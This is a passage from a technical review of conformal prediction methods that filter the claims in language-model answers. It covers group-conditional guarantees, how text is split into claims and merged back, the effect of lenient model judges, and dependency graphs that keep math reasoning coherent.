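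In each of 200 trials, they calibrated on 5,890 biographies and tested on 2,500, once with a single threshold and once with the conditional method. They divided the test biographies into five bands by page views. The single threshold's error rate varied from band to band, while the conditional method was accurate regardless of the page's popularity. The conditional method kept more claims about people with popular pages and fewer about obscure people, about whom the model was less certain.

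The theorem does not strictly cover the five bands, because an indicator for "fewer than 100 views" is not a cubic function of views. The accuracy within bands is therefore an empirical result, and it depends on the safe thresholds changing fairly smoothly with fame. The evidence is thinnest for the most obscure people, because only 1.5% of the biographies had fewer than 100 page views, or fewer than 40 in a test set of 2,500.

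Cherian and colleagues also train better claim scores and let the error rate vary between prompts, mainly to keep more text. Other researchers have since tried to provide group guarantees while deleting less.

### Separate thresholds with a better score

Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, return to one threshold per group but change the score, so that an answer's safe threshold no longer depends only on its highest-scoring false claim. They multiply together the claims' estimated probabilities of being true, starting from the highest, and keep claims as long as the product stays above the group's threshold. If the estimates were exact and the claims independent, the product would be the probability that all the claims kept so far are true. Calibration corrects for the errors in the estimates and the dependence between claims.

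The probabilities come from three models, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3, with weights fitted separately for each group. Answers are grouped by an index that uses their wording to estimate how likely they are to contain false claims. Noh and colleagues also ran the product rule on the same frequency scores as the older methods, to separate its effect from that of the three models. The table shows that comparison for medical questions, with a target of 80%.

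| Risk group | Single threshold: coverage / claims kept | Conditional calibration: coverage / claims kept | Product rule: coverage / claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 84% / 7% | 83% / 68% | 82% / 70% |
| Medium | 83% / 6% | 81% / 66% | 81% / 71% |
| High | 73% / 6% | 78% / 43% | 81% / 58% |

As in the easy and hard example, the single threshold allowed too many errors in the high-risk group and too few in the others. The product rule came within two percentage points of the target in every group, and using all three models raised its retention in the high-risk group from 58% to 64%. Even so, at a stricter target of 95%, the full method kept only 30% of the claims on medical questions and 13% in biographies.

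The comparison of retention deserves some caution, because group guarantees usually require removing more text, yet the single threshold kept only about a tenth as much as conditional calibration. On ExpertQA, a set of questions written and checked by specialists, the single threshold's coverage was 91% whether the target was 80%, 90% or 95%. The theorem rules out an average of 91% at a 95% target when the splits are random, so the baseline must have departed from the proven method. The likely cause is the tied frequency scores described earlier.

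A simpler explanation for the shortfall of conditional calibration in the high-risk group is that its guarantee covers only the features it receives, and Noh and colleagues apparently used the original features without adding an indicator for each of their own groups. They argue that simple linear features cannot capture groups based on meaning. Prompt length and average scores cannot, but an indicator can represent any group that a program can recognize.

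Liu and Wu's *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2025) addresses both single claims and whole answers. According to Noh and colleagues, it applies two techniques across demographic subgroups. Multicalibration adjusts the claim scores so that, within each group, about 90% of the claims scored 0.9 are true. Multivalid conformal prediction sets thresholds for whole answers so that coverage holds for each group and at each threshold level.

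Meeting the second requirement can mean discarding many more claims. Noh and colleagues built a multivalid filter based on earlier work by Jung and co-authors, and compared it with their own method on biographies. At an 80% target, the multivalid filter kept between 3% and 11% of the claims, depending on the risk group, while their own method kept 40% to 45% with about the same coverage. The multivalid filter was not Liu and Wu's system, so these results indicate how many claims the stronger guarantee can remove, but not how well Liu and Wu's version performs.

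### Adapting to prompts without naming groups

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) adapts the threshold to each prompt without using groups. The method turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and trains a small neural network to predict the safe threshold from it. It divides all the claim scores for that prompt by the prediction, then uses separate data to compute one ordinary conformal threshold for the rescaled scores. The guarantee is only marginal, but it holds however poor the predictions are. Good predictions make coverage more even across topics.

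They tested this on eight topics, with 300 answers per topic and a target of 80%. For answers by Mistral 7B, a single threshold gave coverage of 85.6% on inventions and 73.3% on landmarks. Rescaling changed these to 81.0% and 79.0%. For Gemma-3 12B, it raised coverage on artworks from 65.1% to 81.2%. Across the eight topics, rescaling reduced the average distance from the target from 3.6 points to 0.9 for Mistral and from 6.5 to 0.9 for Gemma. Separate thresholds for each topic came closer, at 0.3 and 0.5 points. The conditional calibration of Cherian and colleagues, this time with topic indicators, was 1.6 and 2.1 points away, always above the target.

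These distances use each topic's average coverage over 100 random splits, so they leave out the variation between calibration sets. Across splits, the rescaled method's coverage on a topic had a standard deviation of about 5 or 6 points, compared with 3 or 4 for the single threshold. Some of that variation is noise from test sets of about 90 answers per topic, but the increase comes from the rescaled method, which uses some of its labels to train the network. An operator with one calibration set can expect larger errors than these averages show.

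Rescaling deleted more claims on topics with too many errors and fewer on topics with too few, without removing more text overall. The average number of claims kept per Mistral answer rose slightly, from 3.66 to 3.73. But every method in the comparison, including the single threshold, removed roughly four fifths of the claims or more.

### Conditional guarantees for sets of answers

Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, apply the same kind of augmented quantile regression to a different output, a set of complete answers. Their method samples several answers, scores them with a second model, and returns those that pass a threshold suited to the prompt's difficulty. As in the work of Quach and colleagues, the guarantee is only that the set contains at least one correct answer.

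In a simulation with a 90% target, a single threshold covered only 57.4% of prompts in the worst of ten difficulty bands, while the conditional method covered 88.7% with slightly smaller sets. The results on real questions were less clear. For school mathematics problems with a 95% target and up to five sampled answers, a single threshold covered 79.9% of the worst band and returned 4.7 answers on average. The version of the conditional method that keeps its full set covered 88.8% of the worst band with 4.6 answers. Returning only the top-ranked answer covered 86.5% of the worst band and 96.4% of problems overall, so the conditional method gained about two points in the worst band by returning more than three extra answers per problem.

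Ye and colleagues also offer a version for an operator with only one calibration set. It lowers the permitted error rate by a margin of order √(log(1/δ)/N), where N is the number of calibration prompts. The resulting rule meets the original target with probability at least 1−δ over calibration sets. The theorem needs extra assumptions, such as a smooth distribution of scores. Its inequality averages over all prompts, even though its title refers to conditional coverage, so it limits the risk from an unlucky calibration set but does not guarantee the target for any particular group of prompts.

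### Who chooses the groups?

The four methods differ in how many labels the experiments used and in who decides which prompts belong together.

| Method | Scope of the guarantee | Calibration data | Who sets the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional calibration | Every feature or group in the regression | 5,890 biographies | The user, by choosing features |
| Separate thresholds with product rule | Each group | 1,500 answers per dataset | The researchers, with rules and metadata |
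| Rescaling by embedding | All prompts on average | 1,680 answers, including those for training the network | Nobody |
| Conditional sets of answers | Functions of the chosen features | 10,000 simulated prompts | The researchers, by choosing features |

The people asking the questions had no say in any of these experiments. Noh and colleagues sort medical questions by phrases such as "should I" or "what is". Their risk index rises when an answer is long or contains numbers or words like "always", and falls when it cites a source. Page views are a sensible measure of fame for biographies, but most questions have no comparable number.

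The choice of groups also has to come before calibration. Ye and colleagues compared several ways of describing difficulty on a set of trivia questions and chose the one with the best overall results. That description divides the questions into two groups, and they measured the improvement on those same groups, so the improvement looks larger than a user should expect from a division fixed in advance.

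A prompt outside every named group has only the marginal guarantee, and even within a group the filter can still be less reliable on hard prompts than on easy ones. A filter that is right 90% of the time on medical questions may be right 95% of the time on colds and 70% of the time on rare diseases. Finer groups reduce this problem but leave fewer labels for each group. When Noh and colleagues divided their answers into 24 groups, with about 60 calibration answers per group, coverage was close to the target on average but varied widely from run to run. Merging groups with similar scores into eight clusters made coverage steadier but gave up the exact guarantee for each group, because a group's coverage can now fall short by as much as its scores differ from those of its cluster.

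## What counts as a claim, and who decides whether it is true?

The theorem assumes that each claim is already labelled true or false. Cherian and colleagues assume calibration data in this form and say only that the labels "might correspond to human verification". Mohri and Hashimoto assume an entailment oracle, a judge that can always decide whether the reference supports a statement. They also take as given the steps of splitting the output into claims and merging claims back into text. In practice, language models usually do both steps and often the judging as well. A factuality rate of 90% therefore applies only to the combination of splitter, merging procedure and judge used to obtain it.

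### One sentence, several lists of claims

Suppose a model writes about an imaginary person: "Maria Keller, a Swiss chemist, joined the University of Basel in 1951 and discovered two enzymes there." Only the year is wrong. A coarse splitter treats the sentence as one claim, while a finer one lists five: Keller was Swiss, she was a chemist, she joined the University of Basel, she joined in 1951, and she discovered two enzymes there. An even finer splitter might add that Basel has a university, that Keller had a job, and that enzymes exist.

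| Split | Claims | False claims | Any false claim? | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 1 | 1 | Yes | 0% |
| Five claims | 5 | 1 | Yes | 80% |
| Five claims and three trivial ones | 8 | 1 | Yes | 87.5% |

Under the strict guarantee, the sentence fails with all three splits, because each contains a false claim. Under a partial guarantee that requires 75% of the claims to be true, it fails with the coarse split but passes with the other two. There is no agreed way to split a text into claims, so Mohri and Hashimoto state the partial guarantee for the list of claims rather than for the text.

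Granularity still affects what the strict filter deletes. To remove the wrong year, the filter deletes the whole sentence under the coarse split, but only one claim in five under the fine one. But a fine splitter may repeat the same mistake in several claims, and the one with the highest score then determines the answer's safe threshold. The guarantee holds for either splitter, as long as the operator uses the same one for calibration and for new answers.

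Splitting a sentence into claims has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, point out that a sentence about plastic bag bans in two states can eventually yield the claim "California exists". They ran four splitters, all based on GPT-4o, on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. One splitter, VeriScore, produced 7,420 claims and captured 56% of the verifiable details in the sentences. Another, DnD, produced 27,717 claims and captured 92%, but it also turned many opinions and other unverifiable remarks into claims. People also found it hard at first to judge which sentences contained a factual claim. Agreement among three annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), rose from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final one.

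A filter that rebuilds its answer from the extracted claims drops whatever the splitter missed, which shortens the answer but adds no errors. A system that deletes bad sentences from the original answer would leave the missed content in, unchecked.

Distortion by the splitter also matters less for filtering than for evaluation. Metropolitansky and Larson found that between 89% and 99% of extracted claims followed from the original text, depending on the splitter. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that a splitter may state someone's correct birth date when the original text did not, so the text gets credit for a fact it got wrong. In filtering, the reader sees the splitter's version, which is also the version the filter scored. If the splitter invents a false claim, calibration counts it like any other false claim.

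### Claims out of context

It is a more serious problem when a claim no longer means what it meant in the answer. In the simplest case, the claim contains a pronoun, and a judge who receives "He won the award in 1962" has to guess who "he" is. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors checked 410 claims from 15 answers by hand. All but one were faithful to the answer, but 13 could not be understood on their own.

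A grammatically complete claim can still lack the context needed to check it. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast about electric vehicles on which a guest, John Smith, argues for government regulation. A fact checker given only the claim "John Smith supports government regulations" may find that he opposes regulating health care and mark it false. In their other example, a man named Miller has been described as the architect of an immigration policy. If the claim is shortened to "Miller has been described as an architect", a fact checker may mark it true because a different Miller designs buildings.

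To measure the effect, they compared the verdict on each claim with the verdict on a version that included all the missing context. The verdicts disagreed for about 11% to 14% of claims, depending on the splitter and the search engine. A language model gave the verdicts, so some of these disagreements may be noise.

Qualifiers such as dates and exceptions cause problems whether or not they are split from the core claim. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." If the splitter keeps this sentence whole, one wrong detail makes all of it count as false. If the splitter separates the parts, the filter may delete the exception and keep the number, which changes the claim. *TriQua* attaches the qualifiers to the core claim but checks each one individually. On 157 biographies, its estimates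 of the share of true facts differed from the human figure by about 8 percentage points on average. Estimates from two other splitters differed by about 9 points, in one case 10, so *TriQua*'s representation helped only a little.

Splitting claims does not reliably make the judge's work easier either. In *MiniCheck* (2024), GPT-4's accuracy barely changed when it checked two to four smaller facts instead of one claim. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helps when the judge has evidence matched to each part. Splitting with matched evidence raised the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) by 0.06 on one dataset, while noisy parts without matching evidence lowered it by 0.07 on another.

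### Putting the claims back together

Mohri and Hashimoto assume that, for any surviving claims c₁, …, cₘ and every reference y*,

y* ⇒ merged text, if and only if y* ⇒ cᵢ for every i.

The method assumes that the merged text is true exactly when every claim in it is true. The lower bound on factuality requires only that the text is true whenever all its claims are true. This weaker assumption can fail in two ways.

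The first is that the merging model adds something. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested biographies rebuilt only from claims that had passed a fact check. With perfect splitting and merging, they would have been 100% factual. They scored 94.4% when the original text came from Mistral and 92.7% when it came from Llama 2. In a sample of 20 texts with errors, merging had caused the errors in 5. If merging typically causes a quarter of the shortfall, it lowers the score by only 1 or 2 percentage points, but the share of answers with at least one merging error can be higher. The merging model, Llama-3-8B, was small, and a current model would probably make fewer such errors.

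True claims can also add up to a false picture. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) asked models for biographies of people who share a name with someone else on Wikipedia. One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, combining a swimmer's birth year with a football coach's year of death. Each claim has support on Wikipedia, so the text received a perfect score from FActScore, the standard claim-by-claim measure. When human annotators required all claims about one apparent person to fit one real person, scores for two open models fell by 8% to 16%. ChatGPT mixed people up much less often.

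Deletion can create the same kind of problem. Suppose an answer says that prosecutors charged a banker with fraud in 2020 and that a court acquitted her in 2021. If the acquittal has a low confidence score, the filter removes it and keeps the charge. The remaining text is true, so it counts as a success under the theorem, but it gives readers a worse impression of the banker than the facts justify.

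A milder case occurred in Mohri and Hashimoto's own experiment. Asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people with that name and included a note that it was unclear which one the user meant. The filtered answer described only the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes. A reader interested in one of the others would not learn from it that they existed.

True claims can also mislead through their order. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built 1,303 test cases by rearranging the events in accurate summaries. In one summary, a woman goes out with another man after leaving a violent partner. The rearranged version makes her evening out appear to have provoked the violence. FActScore rated the accurate version above the misleading one in 50.5% of cases, where guessing gives 50%. The best evaluator, GPT-4o mini reading the whole text,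 did so in 64.2%. Larger models would presumably do better, but no judge can detect a misleading order if it is given the claims one at a time.

The theorem would allow a judge to read the merged text instead, at every possible cut-off, and reject misleading versions. For an answer with ten claims, the judge would have to check up to ten non-empty versions. As an easier precaution, Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing the list of claims next to the prose, which lets the reader catch a merging error but not an omission.

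### True according to whom?

In these experiments, "factual" means that a particular judge accepted the claim after comparing it with a particular reference. Mohri and Hashimoto used Google to sort claims into four categories, accepting the factual and subjective ones and rejecting the false and unverifiable ones. A remark that an athlete is admirably determined could therefore count as "factual", while a true but undocumented detail about her childhood would count as an error. They labeled the claims themselves because they had found extensive mistakes in earlier work by crowd workers.

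Other researchers use different criteria. Rubashevskii and colleagues accept a claim when its support score, which can come from an automatic entailment model, exceeds a fixed cut-off. In *Calibration Is Not Verification*, Rahali, Wang and Liu (2026) reject every claim that the evidence does not support, even if the evidence does not contradict it. They state that their guarantee is relative to the reference labels.

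The choice of which claims count as false can change the error rate several times over. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), professional annotators checked 1,913 claims from model answers to questions about rumors on Japanese social media. The evidence contradicted 13.1% of the claims and was insufficient for another 29.2%, while 9.1% were opinions or otherwise impossible to evaluate. The error rate is 13% if only contradicted claims count as false, 42% if claims with insufficient evidence are added, and 51% if those that can't be evaluated are also included.

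Niwa and colleagues also fixed a reference date and a list of 1,397 acceptable web domains before the annotators began. The date matters because the answers to 46% of the questions can change over time, so a calibration label that was correct last year may be wrong now.

Checking each claim this carefully cost about $7.50, and the answers contained 11.3 claims on average, so labeling 500 calibration answers to the same standard would cost about $42,000. This expense helps explain why researchers use model judges.

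### What a lenient judge costs

The calibrated threshold limits how often the judge would object to a filtered answer. It says nothing about false claims that the judge accepts. Let

- J be the event that the judge would reject at least one claim in the filtered answer, and
- M be the event that the filtered answer contains a false claim that the judge would accept.

If the filtered answer contains a false claim, the judge either rejects that claim or accepts it, so J or M must occur. Calibration ensures that P(J) ≤ α. If P(M) = ε, then

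P(the filtered answer contains a false claim) ≤ P(J) + P(M) ≤ α + ε.

With α = 0.10 and ε = 0.08, as many as 18% of filtered answers may contain a false claim, although the judge's labels would show 10% or less. The true rate is lower than 18% if some answers contain both kinds of error, or if the judge sometimes rejects true claims.

ε refers to whole answers, so it can be much larger than the judge's error rate on single claims. If an answer keeps eight claims and each has a 1% chance of being both false and accepted, ε can reach 8%. A larger calibration set does not reduce it, because the judge makes the same kind of mistake on the additional answers.

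If a judge rejects true claims, the guarantee still holds, but the safe thresholds rise and the filter deletes more than necessary. Random labeling errors mostly have this effect. If an annotator mislabels 5% of claims at random, an answer with ten true claims has a 40% chance of appearing to contain an error (1 − 0.95¹⁰). *SCOPE* (2026) demonstrates the effect in a related system, in which a model chooses the better of two responses and abstains when unsure. With a target error rate of 10%, the true error rate stayed below the target even when up to 20% of the calibration labels were flipped at random. But at 20%, the system in many cases answered almost nothing. A judge that consistently accepts a certain kind of false claim is more dangerous, because calibration doesn't reveal the error.

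### How well model judges agree with people

When GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 judged factual consistency in *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark on long documents, they agreed with human annotators about 91% of the time. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77 and 0.79, and the best judge, Qwen3.6-Plus, reached 0.88. Agreement among the human annotators themselves was only 0.61 (alpha), so some of the remaining disagreement is over cases where people also disagree.

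In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), which covers geography questions, Claude Fable 5.1 agreed with a human annotator on 91.6% of verdicts when the labels were "acceptable" and "error", and on 85.0% when there were four labels. In 51 cases the model accepted a conclusion that rested on a false claim, because it assessed the conclusion separately from that claim. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 was stricter than the annotator and flagged 12 claims that the annotator considered supported.

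A judge can agree with human labels on nearly every response and still miss every error. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) compared a judge with human labels on whether a description was faithful, using 105 responses from five recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The judge matched the human labels on 102 responses, but it had called every response faithful, so it missed all three that the authors considered inaccurate. Three cases are too few to estimate a detection rate, but they show why an operator should ask what share of false claims the judge catches.

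The best evidence on whole answers comes from older judges. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five of them on 11 human-labeled datasets, counting a response as supported only if all its claims were. On summaries of media interviews, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the share of unsupported claims by up to 12.9 percentage points, and the share of responses containing one by up to 29.8 points. Because false alarms cancel out some of the misses in these figures, at least 29.8% of responses in the worst case contained an unsupported claim that the judge had accepted, which is a lower limit on ε for unfiltered text. Filtering would remove some of those claims, and newer judges should miss fewer.

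Godbole and Jia also found that the judges caught only about half of the unsupported claims that closely copied the source's wording, both in summaries and in long answers. This suggests the errors are not random. If the scoring rule also favors such wording, the filter will tend to keep the same false claims that the judges accept.

### Calibrating with imperfect labels

Statisticians have developed several ways to calibrate with faulty or missing labels, mostly for classifiers. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains that a threshold computed from noisy labels comes with a guarantee about the noisy labels. If the errors are uniformly random and their rate is known, one can estimate the score that the correct label would have received. A lenient judge does not fit that assumption, because its errors go mainly in one direction. *Split Conformal Classification with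 Unsupervised Calibration* (2025) needs no calibration labels because it reuses the labeled training data. Given a few thousand examples, it reports coverage within 2 percentage points of the target with high probability. Users of commercial language models usually have no such training data.

A more promising approach for filtering combines many automatic labels with a few human ones. *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) develops it for general error rates and tests it on image classification, among other tasks. The idea behind prediction-powered inference is to measure how wrong the automatic labels are and to correct for it:

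estimated error rate = automatic rate on the large set + (human rate − automatic rate on the small set).

Suppose a model judge finds false claims in 6% of 5,000 filtered answers. People check another 300 and find false claims in 11%, while the judge flags 7% of the same 300. Adding the 4-point difference to the judge's 6% gives an estimate of 10%. The method then adds a margin for sampling error, about 2 points here if the judge raises no false alarms, and accepts a threshold only if the total is below the target. The guarantee holds with a chosen probability over the draw of the data, like the one Quach and colleagues give for sets of answers. It holds even if the judge is poor, but a poor judge makes the margin wider, and people still have to check complete filtered answers.

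An operator who wants to keep the ordinary conformal procedure can use the human checks to estimate ε and then lower α. If ε is 0.08 and the goal is a true error rate of 10%, α has to be 0.02. The stricter threshold can only remove claims, so it cannot increase ε, but the filter then deletes more text and needs at least 49 calibration answers. Estimating ε also requires a reasonable sample. If people check 100 filtered answers and find no false claim that the judge accepted, ε could still be as high as 3%.

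## What if one claim depends on another?

A problem in the MATH dataset gives four points on a straight line, (2, −5), (p, −14), (p+2, −17) and (13, q), and asks for p + q. GPT-4's solution begins with these steps:

1. The slope of the line is −3/2 (from the second and third points).
2. The slope is also −9/(p−2) (from the first and second points).
3. Setting these equal gives −3/2 = −9/(p−2).

The solution then correctly finds p = 8, but an error in step 7 gives q = −16.5 instead of −21.5, so the final answer in step 8 is also wrong. At α = 0.1, Mohri and Hashimoto's filter removes both errors. It also deletes step 2 but keeps step 3, so the reader must set "these" equal after seeing only one slope. Every remaining claim is true, so the filter has met its guarantee.

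The example comes from *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, by Maxon Rubin-Toles and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania. They accept that judging claims one at a time suits biographies, but argue that a step in a piece of reasoning is only as good as the steps that lead to it. They therefore propose a stricter standard. An ordered list of claims (y₁, …, yₙ) is coherently factual if, for every i,

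yᵢ is deducible from (y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁), the question and accepted knowledge.

The filtered solution above fails at step 3. Rubin-Toles and colleagues leave "deducible" undefined because what counts as deducible depends on the reader. A professional mathematician needs fewer intermediate steps than a schoolchild. What counts as accepted knowledge also depends on the question. A solution can normally assume that √2 is irrational, but not if the question asks for a proof of that fact. The definition doesn't require relevance, so a logically consistent digression would pass, although the models' outputs in their experiments reliably addressed the question.

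### The graph of supporting claims

To apply this standard, a filter needs a record of which claims rely on which. After a splitter divides the solution into claims, GPT-4o creates a deducibility graph, with an arrow from each claim to the claims that rely on it. In the example, arrows run from steps 1 and 2 to step 3. A claim's ancestors are the claims that support it, directly or through other claims.

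An ideal graph would also show which claims follow from accepted knowledge. Anyone who had one could keep those claims and would not need conformal prediction. GPT-4o's graphs show only which claims rely on which. The prompt requires an arrow even when one wrong step relies on another, and half of the graphs with any false claims had arrows between false claims. These arrows are useful because deleting the first mistake also deletes the steps built on it.

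At each cut-off, the filter keeps the claims that score above it and then deletes every claim with a missing ancestor. The result is a candidate, and a solution with n claims has at most n+1 of them, from the complete solution down to the empty one. The safe threshold is the lowest cut-off at which, and above which, every candidate is coherently factual. The rest of the calibration is the same as in the original method. (The paper uses risk scores, which run in the opposite direction from confidence scores, but the procedure is equivalent.)

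### An example with four steps

Suppose the model makes its mistake earlier and, in step 4, concludes from step 3 that p = 10. The four steps have confidence scores of 0.90, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.60.

| Cut-off | Steps that score above it | Steps left after the ancestor rule | Coherently factual? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | No, step 4 is false |
| 0.50 | 1, 3, 4 | 1 | Yes |
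| 0.60 | 1, 3 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.80 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.90 | none | none | Yes |

The safe threshold is 0.50. Without the graph, the filter would need a threshold of 0.60 to remove the false claim, and would then keep steps 1 and 3, leaving the same gap as before. With the graph, a lower threshold is enough because removing step 2 also removes step 4. However, the filter also removes step 3, which is true and has a high score, because a single low score early in a solution can remove everything that relies on it.

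Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried to soften this effect by averaging each claim's frequency score with the median score of the claims that rely on it. In the example, this raises the score of step 2 from 0.50 to 0.60, since the steps that rely on it score 0.80 and 0.60. They chose equal weights for the two parts after trying a range. If they tried them on the calibration problems, they broke the rule that the score must be fixed beforehand, though this probably made little difference because they adjusted only one number.

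### Why the two bounds need different assumptions

The probability that the filtered solution is coherently factual lies between 1−α and 1−α + 1/(n+1), where n is now the number of calibration solutions. These are the same bounds as in Mohri and Hashimoto's theorem.

The lower bound does not depend on the quality of the graph. The earlier proof still applies because every candidate at or above the safe threshold is coherent by definition. The proof assumes only exchangeability and correct verdicts on the candidates during calibration. If GPT-4o draws a bad graph, more candidates will be incoherent, so the safe thresholds will rise and the filter will delete more text.

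Those verdicts take a lot of work, because someone has to read each candidate as a whole. Rubin-Toles and colleagues call such labels the gold standard, and also tried a silver standard that takes less work. An annotator decides whether each claim would be true if all its ancestors were, and a candidate passes if it has no missing ancestors and no rejected claims. These labels assume the graph is correct. If the arrow from step 2 to step 3 is missing, a candidate with steps 1 and 3 but not step 2 can pass, and calibration cannot detect the gap. The lower bound then applies to the labels but not to coherence itself, much as with a lenient judge.

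Later work has the same problem. *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) also keeps only sets of claims that include all their ancestors. Its labels come from a language model that sees the official solution and the graph, so an error in the graph could also lead to wrong labels.

The upper bound does require a good graph. It holds only if a solution filtered below its safe threshold is always incoherent, which requires the graph to meet two conditions. First, if a set of claims that includes all its ancestors can be arranged coherently, every arrangement that puts ancestors first must be coherent. Second, if such a set cannot be arranged coherently, adding more claims must not make it coherent. A missing arrow from step 2 to step 3 violates the second condition, because steps 1 and 3 are incoherent on their own but become coherent when step 2 is added. The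 filter would then be right more often than the upper bound allows and would delete more than necessary. Extra arrows are less harmful and only cause some unnecessary deletions. As with the original filter, the upper bound can also fail if many solutions contain no errors.

The paper compares ten of GPT-4o's graphs with graphs made by hand, and all ten met both conditions. Because the sample is small, this result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%. Only four of ten graphs by Llama-3.1-70B met both conditions.

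### Results on MATH and FELM

Rubin-Toles and colleagues reused Mohri and Hashimoto's MATH problems and GPT-4 solutions, with a calibration set of 50. They calibrated with silver labels and tested with gold ones, and the share of coherently factual solutions stayed within both bounds. At 90% factuality, the filter kept close to 80% of the claims (the abstract says "80% or more"). At 85% factuality, it kept nearly 90%. Before filtering, 28% of the solutions contained an error, or about 14 out of 50, so these percentages depend on only a few faulty solutions.

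The claim-by-claim filter missed its target under the stricter standard. One repair is to run that filter first and then delete every claim with a missing ancestor. This makes the text coherent, but the filter's threshold is already high enough to remove the false claims one by one, and the second step removes still more claims. This method was more accurate than the user had asked for and kept less text than calibrating on the candidates directly.

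FELM, the second dataset, contains word problems and other reasoning questions. The claim-by-claim filter again missed every target, while the graph method came close to them. FELM had only silver labels, so this test could not reveal errors in the graphs.

Coherent solutions were also easier to check. When GPT-4o graded filtered solutions that GPT-4 had written, it raised a false alarm on 17% of the coherent ones and 32% of those filtered claim by claim. It missed errors in 2% of the coherent ones and 5% of the others. The comparison used only pairs whose texts differed and in which either both solutions contained false claims or neither did.

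In another test, GPT-4 received the question and the filtered solution and had to complete the solution. The completed solution counted as correct only if all the added reasoning was right.

| Target error rate α | Error rate of original solutions | After completing coherent text | After completing independently filtered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 28% | 10% | 26% |
| 0.10 | 28% | 10.88% | 16.56% |
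| 0.15 | 28% | 14% | 18.84% |

The advantage at α = 0.10 is about three problems in 50. The 26% in the first row is more informative because it suggests that a second attempt alone does not help much. The conformal guarantee covers the filtered text but not the steps that GPT-4 adds to it.

The method applies less widely than the original filter. GPT-4o struggled to draw graphs for long solutions with many claims, where dependence matters most. For biographies, its graphs were nonsensical and contained loops. This is unsurprising, since a person's date of birth does not follow from their profession, or vice versa.

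### A larger test

*Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) repeated the experiment on 202 MATH problems with solutions by GPT-5-mini. Two annotators checked the claims and the graphs. Although 81.2% of the solutions were entirely correct before filtering, the original scoring rule kept only 3.33 of about 7.3 claims per solution (46%) at a 90% target, compared with 80% in the first study. One possible reason is that a stronger model repeats the errors it still makes, so frequency scoring cannot distinguish them from true claims.

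Frequency scoring also has trouble with unusual methods. In one case, GPT-5-mini solved a problem with Vieta's formulas, which relate the roots of a polynomial to its coefficients. All 12 claims in the solution were correct, but the model rarely used this method when it solved the problem again, so key steps received a frequency of zero. At α = 0.06, the filter deleted all 12 claims.

Hittesdorf and colleagues trained a scoring rule on 30 features, including frequency, consistency with ancestors and position in the graph. At the 90% target, it kept an average of 5.99 claims, with coverage of 89.6%. In the Vieta case, it kept nine of the 12 claims. For one of the recovered claims, about 60% of the score came from its place in the list and the number of claims linked to it in the graph, neither of which measures whether the claim is true. They acknowledge that the rule may not generalize to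 reasoning that is well structured but wrong. On MATH, the rule deleted every claim at targets of 98% and above.

### Keeping only the opening steps

A filter can avoid the need for a graph by never keeping a step without all the steps before it. Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, give each step a risk score and keep the solution up to the first step whose score exceeds a threshold λ. They choose the largest λ for which

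(1 + number of calibration solutions with an error in the part kept) / (n+1) ≤ α.

The probability that a new solution's opening part contains an error is then at most α. The steps can depend on one another in any way, because only whole solutions have to be exchangeable.

An example from Cheung and colleagues shows how a filter that ignores dependence can let a false claim through. James has 30 fire, 20 grass and 40 water cards, loses 8 water cards and buys 14 grass cards. The model must calculate the chance of drawing a water card. It computes the new total as 90 + 14 = 104, leaving out the 8 lost cards, and gets 31% instead of 33%. The wrong total has a risk score of 0.473, but the final answer has a score of 0.000, presumably because it follows correctly from the line above. At a threshold of 0.156, a claim-by-claim filter would delete the wrong total and keep the wrong answer. Their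 method stops before the wrong total, and a second attempt from that point gives 33%.

With α at 0.05, the method kept 82% of the steps on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 97% on a set of arithmetic problems. It is equivalent to using a graph in which each step depends on the one before. Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried such a chain on MATH and found that it kept fewer claims than GPT-4o's graphs did for most targets, because removing one doubtful step also removes all later steps, including those that don't depend on it.

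### Stopping or correcting the model as it writes

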